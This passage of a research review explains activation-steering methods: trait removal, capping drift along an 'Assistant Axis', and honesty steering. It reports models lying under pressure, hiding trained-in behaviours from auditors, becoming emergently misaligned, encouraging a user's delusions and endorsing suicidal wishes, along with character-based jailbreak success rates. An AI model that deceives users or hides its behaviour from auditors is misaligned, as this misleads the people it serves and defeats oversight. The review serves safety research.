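A researcher who knows the direction u of an unwanted feature, such as warmth, can use the removal formula to take that feature out of a steering vector. In the flattery example, the first entry stands for warmth, so removing the component along u = (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

Xenos and colleagues address the harder case, in which nobody has identified the unwanted feature. Their method needs examples of several traits or concepts, and measures every activation from the average of the groups' means. It then looks for directions along which the target's activations have large projections and those of the other groups have small ones. For a direction w of length 1, it calculates

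score(w) = average of (h · w)² over the target's examples − r × the same average over the other groups

where r sets how heavily to penalise variation in the other groups. The method keeps the k perpendicular directions with the highest total score, which together form a subspace, and discards whatever part of the steering vector lies outside it. If warmth varies a lot among the other groups, it scores badly, and the vector loses much of its warmth. The program still adds just one vector to the model.

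To test the idea, the researchers drew about 90% of the examples from a single topic. This lowered an unfiltered vector's score from 0.565 to 0.306 on AxBench, a benchmark that rates steering towards many concepts on a scale from 0 to 2. The filtered vector scored 0.543 with the same skewed examples, close to the 0.583 they got by removing the known topic direction.

Across three models and four kinds of task, the method beat six other steering methods in all 12 comparisons. On AxBench it led the best of them by 48 to 70%, and 23 human raters ranked the methods much as the LLM judge did. Some margins were small, such as 83.1 against 82.9 for the runner-up on personality in Llama-3.1-8B. With default settings, the method fell behind the best tuned version of any other method on personality in two of the three models.

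Prompting remained the strongest method on AxBench, scoring 0.97 against 0.78 on Llama, but the filtered vectors beat it on personality in all three models. This fits the rest of the evidence that steering can compete with prompts on broad traits, but that prompts work better when a developer wants something specific.

### Curved paths

Adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line, but real activations may lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The researchers averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve for days of the week is a loop.

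Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. A straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes about 0.22 from the centre at its midpoint, where there is no day at all. Travelling the same distance around the circle instead passes through Wednesday and Thursday. In formulas, with t running from 0 to 1, the two paths are

straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

where h₀ and h₁ are the start and end activations, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, and s converts a position back into an activation.

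The model's answers changed as this picture predicts. Probability moved smoothly from one day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances between activations with distances between the model's natural answers. Distances along the curve matched better than straight-line distances, with correlations of 0.99 versus 0.89 for weekdays, 0.89 versus 0.53 for months, 0.999 versus 0.71 for letters, and 0.999 versus 0.36 for ages.

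All four tasks have a known order, which makes the curve easy to fit. Flattering replies have no agreed order, and a researcher would need examples at many intensities to look for one. The method also replaces an activation instead of adding to it. That does little harm when the answer is a single word, but in a long reply it would probably erase information the model needs. The main lesson for character traits is that the midpoint between two good settings may not be a good setting.

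### Writing steering into the weights

Some forms of steering can become a permanent part of the model. Adding a constant vector at one layer is the same as giving that layer a bias, a fixed list of numbers that it adds to its output. Removing a direction everywhere has the same effect as deleting it from every set of weights that writes to the residual stream.

A strength that varies with the activations can also fit into the weights. An MLP multiplies its neurons' activations, a, by a matrix W and adds the result to the stream. Suppose a developer changes W to W + vuᵀ, where u holds one number per neuron. The MLP now adds

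(W + vuᵀ)a = Wa + (u · a)v

which is its old output plus the steering vector v at strength u · a. With u = (1, 0, 0.5), a token whose neuron activations are (2, 1, 4) gets a strength of 4, and one with (0, 3, 1) gets 0.5.

This identity settled an argument in November 2026 about GPT-6 Astra's fix for looping in Qwen3.5-0.8B. For *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked Astra to improve the model's mathematics without any training. Astra edited 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. They saw this as a new kind of programming, in which language models read and write weights directly.

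Before the edit, 93% of the small model's answers reached the length limit. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains that Astra changed two layers so that their output opposed the looping direction. ZhiW and three co-authors then showed that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations, as in the formula above. They improved on the edit by training the part that sets the strength. The edit helped by reducing looping, not by teaching the model mathematics, since Astra could not achieve a meaningful gain on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

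Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, arrived at a constant form of steering by training a small number of weights in the same model instead of changing its activations directly. Training mostly changed weights whose inputs barely vary from token to token, so the changes added a nearly constant amount to the output. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to weights with such inputs. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, training between 140 and 139,750 weights raised accuracy from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%, while changing 1,398 weights at random positions gave only 16.3%.

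Syed also reproduced Astra's edit, which scored 52.1% with the longer limit of 32,768 tokens. Adding a half-strength version of the trained edit raised the score to 62.2%, so the effects of the two edits did not fully overlap.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives a more general link between steering and fine-tuning, but the result is first-order, so it is accurate for small changes. Methods that choose layers for each input or follow a curve do not reduce to a simple weight edit of this kind. Where a weight edit is possible, it needs no extra program while the model runs, but the developer can no longer switch the steering off for one conversation.

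### Combining several traits

Developers usually want to set more than one trait, which they can try to do by adding the trait vectors together. Feng and colleagues argue that this works because trait directions are nearly perpendicular. They extracted vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait and found that adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Their system can also choose new vector strengths at every turn of a conversation. It scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning.

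However, Feng and colleagues' own results show some overlap between traits. Steering towards nervousness raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points, but it also raised the carelessness score by 15.4. They consider such side effects predictable enough to work with.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found much larger side effects on other traits. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on each Big Five trait and had GPT-4o-mini score all five traits from 1 to 5. In Llama, steering openness up rather than down raised the openness score by 3.1 points but lowered the neuroticism score by 3.5. In eight of the ten combinations of model and trait, another trait moved as much as the target or more.

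Making the vectors exactly perpendicular helped only a little. Averaged over the ten cases, the largest change in another trait fell from 2.85 points to 2.55. The replies also became less fluent. For extraversion, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering up and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering down, although the starting figures come from an earlier paper.

Perpendicular vectors can still interfere because their effects depend on the later layers. If a later layer detects warmth along (0.6, 0.8), then adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) increases warmth. Traits also overlap in ordinary language, so a judge may reasonably score an enthusiastic reply as open, outgoing and agreeable. Similarly, the 35B study looked for five separate traits in an AI agent and found mostly one, a tendency to act instead of asking the user.

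The two papers' results can both be right, though their conclusions are harder to reconcile. Feng and colleagues mainly tested whether the intended traits moved as expected, while Bhandari and colleagues measured what happened to the other traits. The second test matters more to a developer who wants to change one trait without affecting the others. Near-perpendicular vectors are not enough evidence that traits can be set independently.

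Hoppe and colleagues steered different traits at different layers and found that separately trained vectors quickly made the model incoherent, because each vector changed the activations to which the next was applied. They got better results by training each new vector on a mixture of normal activations and activations already steered by the earlier vectors. With this method, they made Llama-3-8B more extraverted, less agreeable and more neurotic at the same time. But the test replies were at most 20 tokens long, too short to show whether the model would stay coherent through a real conversation.

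*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts one direction for a whole combination of traits instead of adding a separate vector for each trait. For a candid and warm assistant, this would mean comparing answers that are both candid and warm with answers that are neither. Unlike adding vectors, this method doesn't assume that the traits are independent, but every new combination needs its own examples, and ten traits with two settings each make 1,024 combinations.

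## Keeping a model in its assistant character

A chatbot's default character combines many traits, and it too seems to have a direction, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis. At one end are a model's ordinary answers as a helpful assistant, and at the other are its answers when playing characters such as ghosts and bards. They used the axis to track persona drift in three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In Qwen and Llama, they also limited the drift with activation capping.

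### A map of 275 roles

The researchers first drew up a list of 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive, with help from Claude Sonnet 4. For each role, each model answered the same 240 questions under five different system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. One question asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomatic character and an acerbic one should answer differently. For comparison, each model also answered the 240 questions as itself, once with no system prompt and four times with neutral ones.

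An LLM judge separated full role-play from answers in which the model took on some of the role but still called itself an AI. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations within each of these groups, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

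In all three models, the first direction had fantastical or theatrical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator, analyst and consultant at the other. The roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was only 0.03 from the nearer one. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either.

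The result depends partly on which roles are on the list, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is probably incomplete. But they found much the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with 240 traits, ranging from flippant and bitter to calm and methodical.

### From the map to an axis

Lu and colleagues computed the axis by subtracting the average of the full role-play vectors from the average default activation. A flattery vector is also a difference of means, but here the means come from default answers and role-play.

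They recommend this subtraction over using the first principal component because in some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, that component doesn't clearly separate the assistant from other roles. In the three main models, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour as well as describing it. When a system prompt told Qwen it was a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

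Steering models towards the assistant end made jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, work less often. The researchers tested this with 1,100 prompts that combine a harmful character with a harmful question. Without steering, the combined prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the questions alone.

The axis seems to exist before the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Lu and colleagues added it to the activations of two models without this training and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The assistant character may therefore build on helpful human roles that the model learned from ordinary text.

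### Which conversations cause drift

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had one language model play the user and another answer. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each category. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user, so that the results would not depend on one model's habits. They averaged the activations over each reply and projected the average onto the axis.

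Coding conversations stayed near the assistant end. Writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma drifted in some of them, probably because the users asked for particular voices. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models moved away from the assistant end, even though the users were not trying to make them do so. One of these users was a perfectionist graduate student who wrote to the model late at night when no therapist was available.

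A model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide with every turn. A regression using only the text of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation (R²) in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. Earlier turns still matter indirectly, because they shape what the user says next.

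Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models in their assistant character. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a distinctive literary voice moved them away from it. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of insider-trading tips, and it answered several unethical requests. After a series of practical questions, its projection returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

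A model's character may be less stable in coding than these conversations suggest, since coding agents now work for far longer than 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations and found that some drifted substantially in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost at once, others took tens of steps, and one barely changed. Compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, did not reliably undo the drift. *ContextEcho* measures behaviour, not position on the axis. The changes were mainly in tone and in how the models presented themselves, and they don't show that the models wrote worse code.

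### How closely drift tracks harm

Drift matters most if it leads to harm, so Lu and colleagues tested whether it does. They had the model answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then asked it a harmful question. They used 2,750 openings, each followed by 440 harmful questions.

The projection after the first turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the second. The study reports only the size of the correlation, 0.39 to 0.52, but it is negative if a higher projection means more like the assistant. Position on the axis accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation in that rate (the square of the correlation). Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended a great deal on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A low projection is a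 good reason to look more closely at a conversation, but many conversations with low projections will be harmless.

In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening an AI's consciousness and mentioned their family was worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama gradually presented itself as the companion of a distressed user and then endorsed their wish to leave the world behind, missing clear signs of suicidal thoughts. In both conversations, the projection fell as the replies got worse.

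### Activation capping

Steering every activation towards the assistant end could prevent some of this, but Anthropic's summary of the study warns that it might also damage the model's abilities. Activation capping instead sets a limit, τ, and moves an activation only when its projection is below that limit:

h′ = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

Here v has length 1 and points towards the assistant, so τ is a floor on the projection, despite the method's name. Suppose τ is 5 and v is (0.8, 0.6). The activation (3, 1) has a projection of 2.4 + 0.6 = 3, which is 2 below the floor. The program therefore adds 2v, or (1.6, 1.2), and the result, (4.6, 2.2), has a projection of 5. The activation (6, 4) has a projection of 7.2, so the program doesn't change it.

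To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues calculated the projections of 912,000 answers, most of them from models playing roles or showing assigned traits. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections as the floor, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping worked only when they applied it at several neighbouring layers at once. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

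Anyone reproducing this should check which way the vectors point. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) used the published settings for Qwen, whose vectors point away from the assistant. The 25th percentile along those vectors is the 75th along the axis as defined here.

The chosen floor is close to the average projection of the default assistant's answers, so even ordinary replies will often fall below it. In the versions of Qwen that Kumar and colleagues tested, capping changed 32 to 43% of the activations at the capped layers while the model wrote. That is less than constant steering would change, but it is frequent for what Anthropic calls a light-touch intervention.

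With the best settings, harmful answers to the 1,100 jailbreak prompts fell by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Since 65 to 89% of these prompts had worked before, a 60% fall would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working.

The models did about as well as before on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues tested emotional intelligence because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's "soft skills".

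Lu and colleagues also replayed the troubling conversations, using the same user messages but with capping on. Qwen's replies about AI consciousness were more measured and no longer encouraged the user's delusions. Llama detected the signs of serious distress and suggested that the user contact other people. These replies were clearly better, although Lu and colleagues don't claim that they were the best way to respond to someone at risk.

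### How far to trust the 60%

Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor partly by how well each setting worked on the same kind of jailbreak prompt they used for the reported result. Choosing the best of many settings this way tends to exaggerate how well it works. With 1,100 prompts, the chance error in any one rate is only about 1.5 percentage points, so luck cannot explain most of the fall. It is much less certain that capping would work as well on other kinds of jailbreak, particularly ones that don't ask the model to play a character. The replayed conversations can't resolve this uncertainty, because the researchers also used them to check their choice of settings.

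The evidence on natural drift comes almost entirely from simulated users. People checked that the transcripts read naturally, but a language model playing a distressed person may still press harder, or stay on one subject longer, than a real person would. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, assembled 229 real conversations from the WildChat collection in which the opening reply was acceptable and the first violation came later. Because the conversations were selected for that pattern, they can't show how common it is. They also don't show whether the models had moved along the Assistant Axis.

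A harder problem is that a model can have good reasons to leave its default character. A novelist may want a convincing villain, and a language school may want a tutor who plays a waiter. In the drift experiments, even a request to make a text rougher and more ironic lowered the projection. Capping doesn't rule out role-play, since capped Qwen still accepted the role of the insider-trading broker while declining or redirecting the harmful requests. But none of the four benchmarks measures how well a model plays a role its developer wants.

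The axis may also partly measure tone, which is warmer when supporting someone in distress than when fixing a spreadsheet. The stable emotional-intelligence scores are reassuring, but if many good, warm replies have projections below the floor, the cap would change them unnecessarily.

### The floor does not carry over to other languages

Lu and colleagues built and calibrated the axis in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt it for Qwen in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Sampling noise explains only a little of this difference, since two separately built Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886 to each other. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less like the English one.

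The English axis still worked fairly well for steering. In nine languages, Yoo and colleagues tried a jailbreak that imposes a harmful character on the model. Steering towards the assistant cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%. Each language's own axis had a slightly stronger effect than the English one, but the difference was not statistically reliable at most steering strengths. When they steered away from the assistant, the language's own axis raised the harmful rate by 2.1 percentage points more than the English one did.

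The floor was a bigger problem because the model's average default activation was below the English floor in all 30 other languages, so capping would alter ordinary replies. The change would generally be largest in the languages with the least text. Yoo and colleagues measured the projections but did not run the capped model in these languages, so the effect on its replies is unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts and no human checked the translations, which may account for some of the differences. Even so, anyone using a cap in several languages should set a separate floor for each.

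### A difference that capping did not remove

Capping can help only if the unwanted behaviour depends on the model's position along the axis. In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues published a case where it mostly did not. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen on invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. The documents described the same 1,625 tasks, but one set presented users as mainly trying to help others, and another as mainly trying to exploit others.

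The second, "antisocial" set of documents made the model much more suspicious. It saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. In a simulated fishery, five AI agents shared a lake. With one antisocial agent among four ordinary ones, none of the 15 groups lasted the full 12 months. With an agent trained on the "prosocial" documents instead, 14 of 15 groups did.

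Both kinds of training had moved the model away from its default along the Assistant Axis, and the antisocial model had moved furthest, so persona drift was a plausible explanation. To test this, Kumar and colleagues applied the published cap while the models played a trust game. Each model has $10 and decides how much to send to another player, who receives triple that amount and may return some of it.

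| Model | Average sent without the cap | Average sent with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | $5.78 | $5.55 |
| Antisocial | $4.01 | $3.29 |
| Difference | $1.77 | $2.26 |

The gap grew by more than a quarter, and the models' beliefs about users hardly changed. This makes sense if the axis mainly measures how far a model is from its usual character. A model can be polite, helpful and open about being an AI while still expecting the worst of people.

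The experiment is a demanding test because the change came from training rather than a conversation, and the floor came from the original model. Kumar and colleagues also note that the cap may not have removed every change in persona. When they steered along a direction built from many roles and traits, the amounts sent changed by at most $0.09. They did not test capping on the fishery or on the model's judgements of users' intentions.

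### Showing users the drift

A developer can also show users what a model's activations contain without changing them. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, hosts a public demonstration that shows a model's position on the Assistant Axis during a chat, with and without capping.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab, tested a display of this kind on ordinary users. It used trait directions instead of the Assistant Axis and predicted a chatbot's traits from its system prompt. People designing their own chatbots misjudged 11 of 15 traits. The display increased their trust in the chatbot but didn't change how they revised their designs.

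The team's next display updates after every message. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, in Llama-3.1-8B. Just before each reply, a program takes the activation a at the last token of the user's message and calculates

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

where v is the trait vector and ‖v‖ is its length. A score of 1 means that the activation contains one full trait vector's worth of the trait. After rescaling the scores to make the traits comparable, the interface shows them on a circular chart, plots how a chosen trait has changed, and highlights the trait that moved most.

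In a randomised trial, 246 people chatted for 10 minutes and then rated the chatbot on each trait. One group saw no display, another saw a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and a third saw the live display. Both displays brought people's ratings closer to the internal scores, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The live display did better than the fixed one on the main measure, the average score over the conversation, but not on the secondary measures. People without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, although their ratings were no more accurate.

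The trial judged people's accuracy against the same kind of score that the live display showed them. It therefore shows that people can read and remember the display, but not that they became better at spotting bad behaviour. One participant got supportive replies about making friends and gave the chatbot the top rating for empathy. The researchers counted this as a large error because the chatbot's internal empathy score had been negative on every turn, but the participant is at least as likely to have been right.

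Karny and colleagues checked the scores against system prompts written to produce different levels of each trait, and the scores closely matched the intended levels (R² of at least 0.90). But a direction that tracks explicit instructions well can still give inaccurate scores in an ordinary conversation, where the topic and the user's tone also affect the activations. A stronger trial would have independent people rate the chatbot's replies, and then test whether the display helps users notice when those replies become harmful.

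## Making a model more honest

A model can stay in its assistant character and still lie. If a drug company's system prompt tells it to play down contamination, it may politely assure a customer that a recall was only about faulty packaging. Honesty therefore needs its own steering direction and its own test. Steering has made some open models lie much less under this kind of pressure, but in one model the setting with the best honesty score also made ordinary answers much worse. Other studies have found that fine-tuning or simple prompt changes work better.

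### Testing honesty apart from knowledge

Most of this research uses MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a factual proposition, such as the earlier one about the US poverty rate, with a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it.

The tester gives the model the pressure prompt and also asks it neutrally about the same proposition three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. An LLM judge works out which answer each reply gives, and a program compares them. A reply under pressure that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, and the honesty score is

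honesty = 1 − (number of lies / number of examples)

The honesty score is the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie, so it includes evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, lied in 26.6% of examples, which gives it an honesty score of 73.4%. But no model that Ren and colleagues compared was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, so at least 27% of Claude's examples must have been evasions or cases without a clear belief. Steering could therefore raise a model's score by making it evade more questions.

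MASK also doesn't measure lies of omission, such as a press release that leaves out the contamination. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time, so a difference of a point or two between methods means little. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that only a few frontier models released since March 2025 have published MASK results.

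### A direction and a boundary from 50 scenarios

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of honesty steering. It covers Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, and the newer Qwen3.6-27B. The honesty direction was built from 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake and the affected user asks about it. In one, the model missed a security flaw while reviewing code.

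Each scenario has two system prompts that describe the same mistake and differ only in a closing instruction, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The scenario also records what the model should disclose, so an answer that omits it counts as dishonest, which it would not in MASK.

The researchers had the model answer under both prompts, averaged the activations over each reply, and trained a logistic-regression probe to tell the honest replies from the dishonest ones. A probe of this kind calculates w · h + b and is undecided when the result is zero. Dividing w by its length gives the honesty direction, v = w / ‖w‖, and the probe is undecided about any activation whose projection on v is

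m = −b / ‖w‖

For example, if w = (4, 3) and b = −15, the length of w is 5, so v = (0.8, 0.6) and m = 3. Activations whose projection onto v is above 3 are on the honest side of the boundary.

A difference of means would give a direction but no boundary. The two methods produced similar directions for honesty in Llama, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 across layers. In Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more, the similarity was 0.80.

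### Three ways to use the direction

Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of steering. In the formulas below, p is a token's projection on v, and α sets the strength.

The fixed method adds the same vector to every token:

h′ = h + αgv

Here g is the gap between the average projections of honest and dishonest replies, so a strength of 1 moves each token by the whole gap.

The target method changes a token only if p is below m. It then moves the token to a set projection, s:

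h′ = h + (s − p)v, where s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺

The target depends on the mean, μ⁺, and the standard deviation, σ⁺, of the honest replies' projections.

The mirror method also changes a token only if p is below m, but the size of the push depends on how far below it is:

h′ = h + 2α(m − p)v

At a strength of 1, this moves the token to its mirror image on the other side of the boundary. Higher strengths move it further.

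Suppose honest replies have an average projection of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and dishonest replies average 1. The boundary is at 3. The table shows where three tokens end up at the strengths the researchers chose for honesty in Llama.

| Original projection | Fixed method, α = 4 | Target method, α = 36 | Mirror method, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (clearly dishonest) | 17.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 |
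| 2.8 (just below the boundary) | 18.8 | 23.0 | 4.4 |
| 6.0 (clearly honest) | 22.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The token at 2.8 might come from an ordinary sentence that has nothing to do with lying. The target method still moves it by 20.2 units, while the mirror method moves it by only 1.6.

The target is also extreme, at 36 standard deviations above the honest average. That standard deviation comes from averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens do. Even so, none of the 50 honest replies can have averaged close to the target. Activation capping, by comparison, would move a token only as far as a set floor.

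### What the extra honesty costs

The researchers first tested the methods on 112 new scenarios about mistakes, with GPT-oss-120B as the judge. Llama scored 24 out of 100 for honesty when told to deflect and 93 when told to be truthful. Steering at layer 26 of 80 raised the deflecting model's score to 75 with the fixed method, 77 with the target method and 62 with the mirror method.

Those scores came from steering the prompt's tokens as well as the reply's. Steering only the reply gave scores between 38 and 42. Heyman and Vandeputte had found no substantial difference between these options for persona traits. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the dishonest instruction before the model starts to answer. If so, part of the effect comes from the model disregarding an instruction to lie, which is useful but narrower than a general tendency to tell the truth.

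They also used their own scenarios to choose the layer and strengths, which probably makes the results look a little better than they should. MASK is a better test because they applied the vector and settings to it unchanged. The table shows the MASK scores alongside two measures of general quality. In AlpacaEval, a judge chooses between the steered and unsteered models' answers to ordinary requests, so 50% means equal quality. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

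| Llama-3.3-70B | MASK honesty | AlpacaEval wins against unsteered model | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 50% by definition | 82.2% |
| Fixed method | 77.1% | about 9% | about 69% |
| Target method | 81.2% | about 9% | 65.8% |
| Mirror method | 75.5% | about 42% | 78.9% |

The target method scored highest on honesty, but its answers lost about 91% of comparisons with those of the unsteered model. Few developers would accept that in a product. The mirror method kept about four fifths of the target method's gain on MASK with much less harm to answer quality, so it is the better choice for this model.

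A developer who checked only for fluent text could have missed the problem. On the mistake scenarios, replies steered with the target method scored 87 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 95 for the unsteered honest model. Coherence scores measure grammar, structure and relevance, so a reply can score well and still be much less useful or accurate than the original.

The damage seems to depend on where the boundary falls. In Llama, harmless tokens from ordinary tasks often have projections near or below it, so the target method treats them as dishonest and moves them a long way. In Qwen, the same method lowered MMLU accuracy by no more than about 0.6 points and raised MASK honesty from 63.2% to 78.4%, compared with 76.0% for the mirror method. A developer could check for this problem beforehand by projecting ordinary answers onto the honesty direction and counting how many tokens fall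 below the boundary.

The effect also lasted through short conversations. The test used 20 five-turn scenarios, some based on scandals such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating. In each turn, a simulated user asked about a different hidden fact. All three methods kept Llama's honesty close to the level it had under a truthful prompt. Llama repeated earlier text most under the fixed method and least under the mirror method. None of the methods slowed the model measurably.

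### Lies in a game, an audit and a badly trained model

The most striking gains came in situations unlike the 50 scenarios. In the deduction game Among Us, two impostors have to deceive the other players, the crewmates. When the researchers steered only the impostors, the crewmates won 95% of games with the target method and 80% with the mirror method, up from 49% without steering.

An impostor can lose because it tells the truth or because it plays badly. Herbster and colleagues attribute the change to honesty because, they say, both methods restored honesty without measurable loss of ability. But their own benchmarks show a loss for the target method on Llama, so bad play may explain some of the rise in the crewmates' win rate to 95%. The mirror method's 80% is better evidence for honesty. Steering also raised the crewmates' win rate with Qwen, whose abilities neither method damaged much,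 so honesty more likely explains much of the effect.

AuditBench tests whether an AI agent acting as investigator can discover behaviours that researchers have trained into a model and that the model doesn't disclose when asked. The investigator found 42 to 44% of them without steering and only 35 to 39% with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool. When it could use the new honesty vector with the target or mirror method, it found 83 to 91%. Auditing is probably the most practical use of the method so far. An auditor can switch steering on for a few questions and then remove it, so a loss of general quality matters much less than in a chatbot.

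In the last test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and MASK honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The researchers then steered this model with the honesty vector from the original Llama. MASK honesty rose to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method, both higher than before the bad training. But misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%, at least half the rate before steering. A model can be open about harmful aims or sincerely give bad advice, so honesty steering may expose such a model but doesn't make it safe.

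Herbster and colleagues conclude that the honesty direction largely survived the fine-tuning, and the vector's continued effect supports this. But they don't report a random-direction control for any of these tests, so it is unclear how much effect a random push of the same size would have had. A large push in any direction could disrupt a model's ability to follow an instruction to lie.

### Spreading the push across layers

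Honesty steering has also worked on smaller models, if less dramatically. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, steered seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They built a direction for each layer from prompts telling the model to act honestly or dishonestly, then steered many layers at once. The strength at layer ℓ followed a bell curve:

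α(ℓ) = exp(−(ℓ − c)² / (2σ²))

The curve is highest at layer c, and σ sets its width. If c is 16 and σ is 4, the strength is 1 at layer 16, about 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and about 0.14 at layers 8 and 24. The table gives MASK honesty scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | No steering | One layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
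| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |

The bell curve beat both alternatives in six of the seven models and did better than no steering in all seven. Steering one layer made two Qwen models less honest, even though the researchers had searched for the best layer and strength. In Mistral, steering one layer worked better than the bell curve, so it would be worth trying both methods on a new model.

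Góral and colleagues tested whether the shape of the curve mattered by spreading the same total strength across layers in other ways. In Llama 3.1 8B, an equal strength at every layer scored 24.3 and a random allocation scored 27.6. Concentrating the strength evenly around the best single layer scored 11.9, worse than no steering. The differences in Qwen 2.5 7B were smaller, but the bell curve still scored highest.

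These results have two weaknesses. The researchers tuned their settings on a quarter of MASK but reported scores for the whole benchmark, including that quarter. They also measured only honesty, so the method might cause the kind of damage that the AlpacaEval comparisons revealed in Llama-3.3-70B. Scores from the two studies are not comparable, because the studies used different models and judges and may have treated evasive replies differently.

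### Where other methods did better

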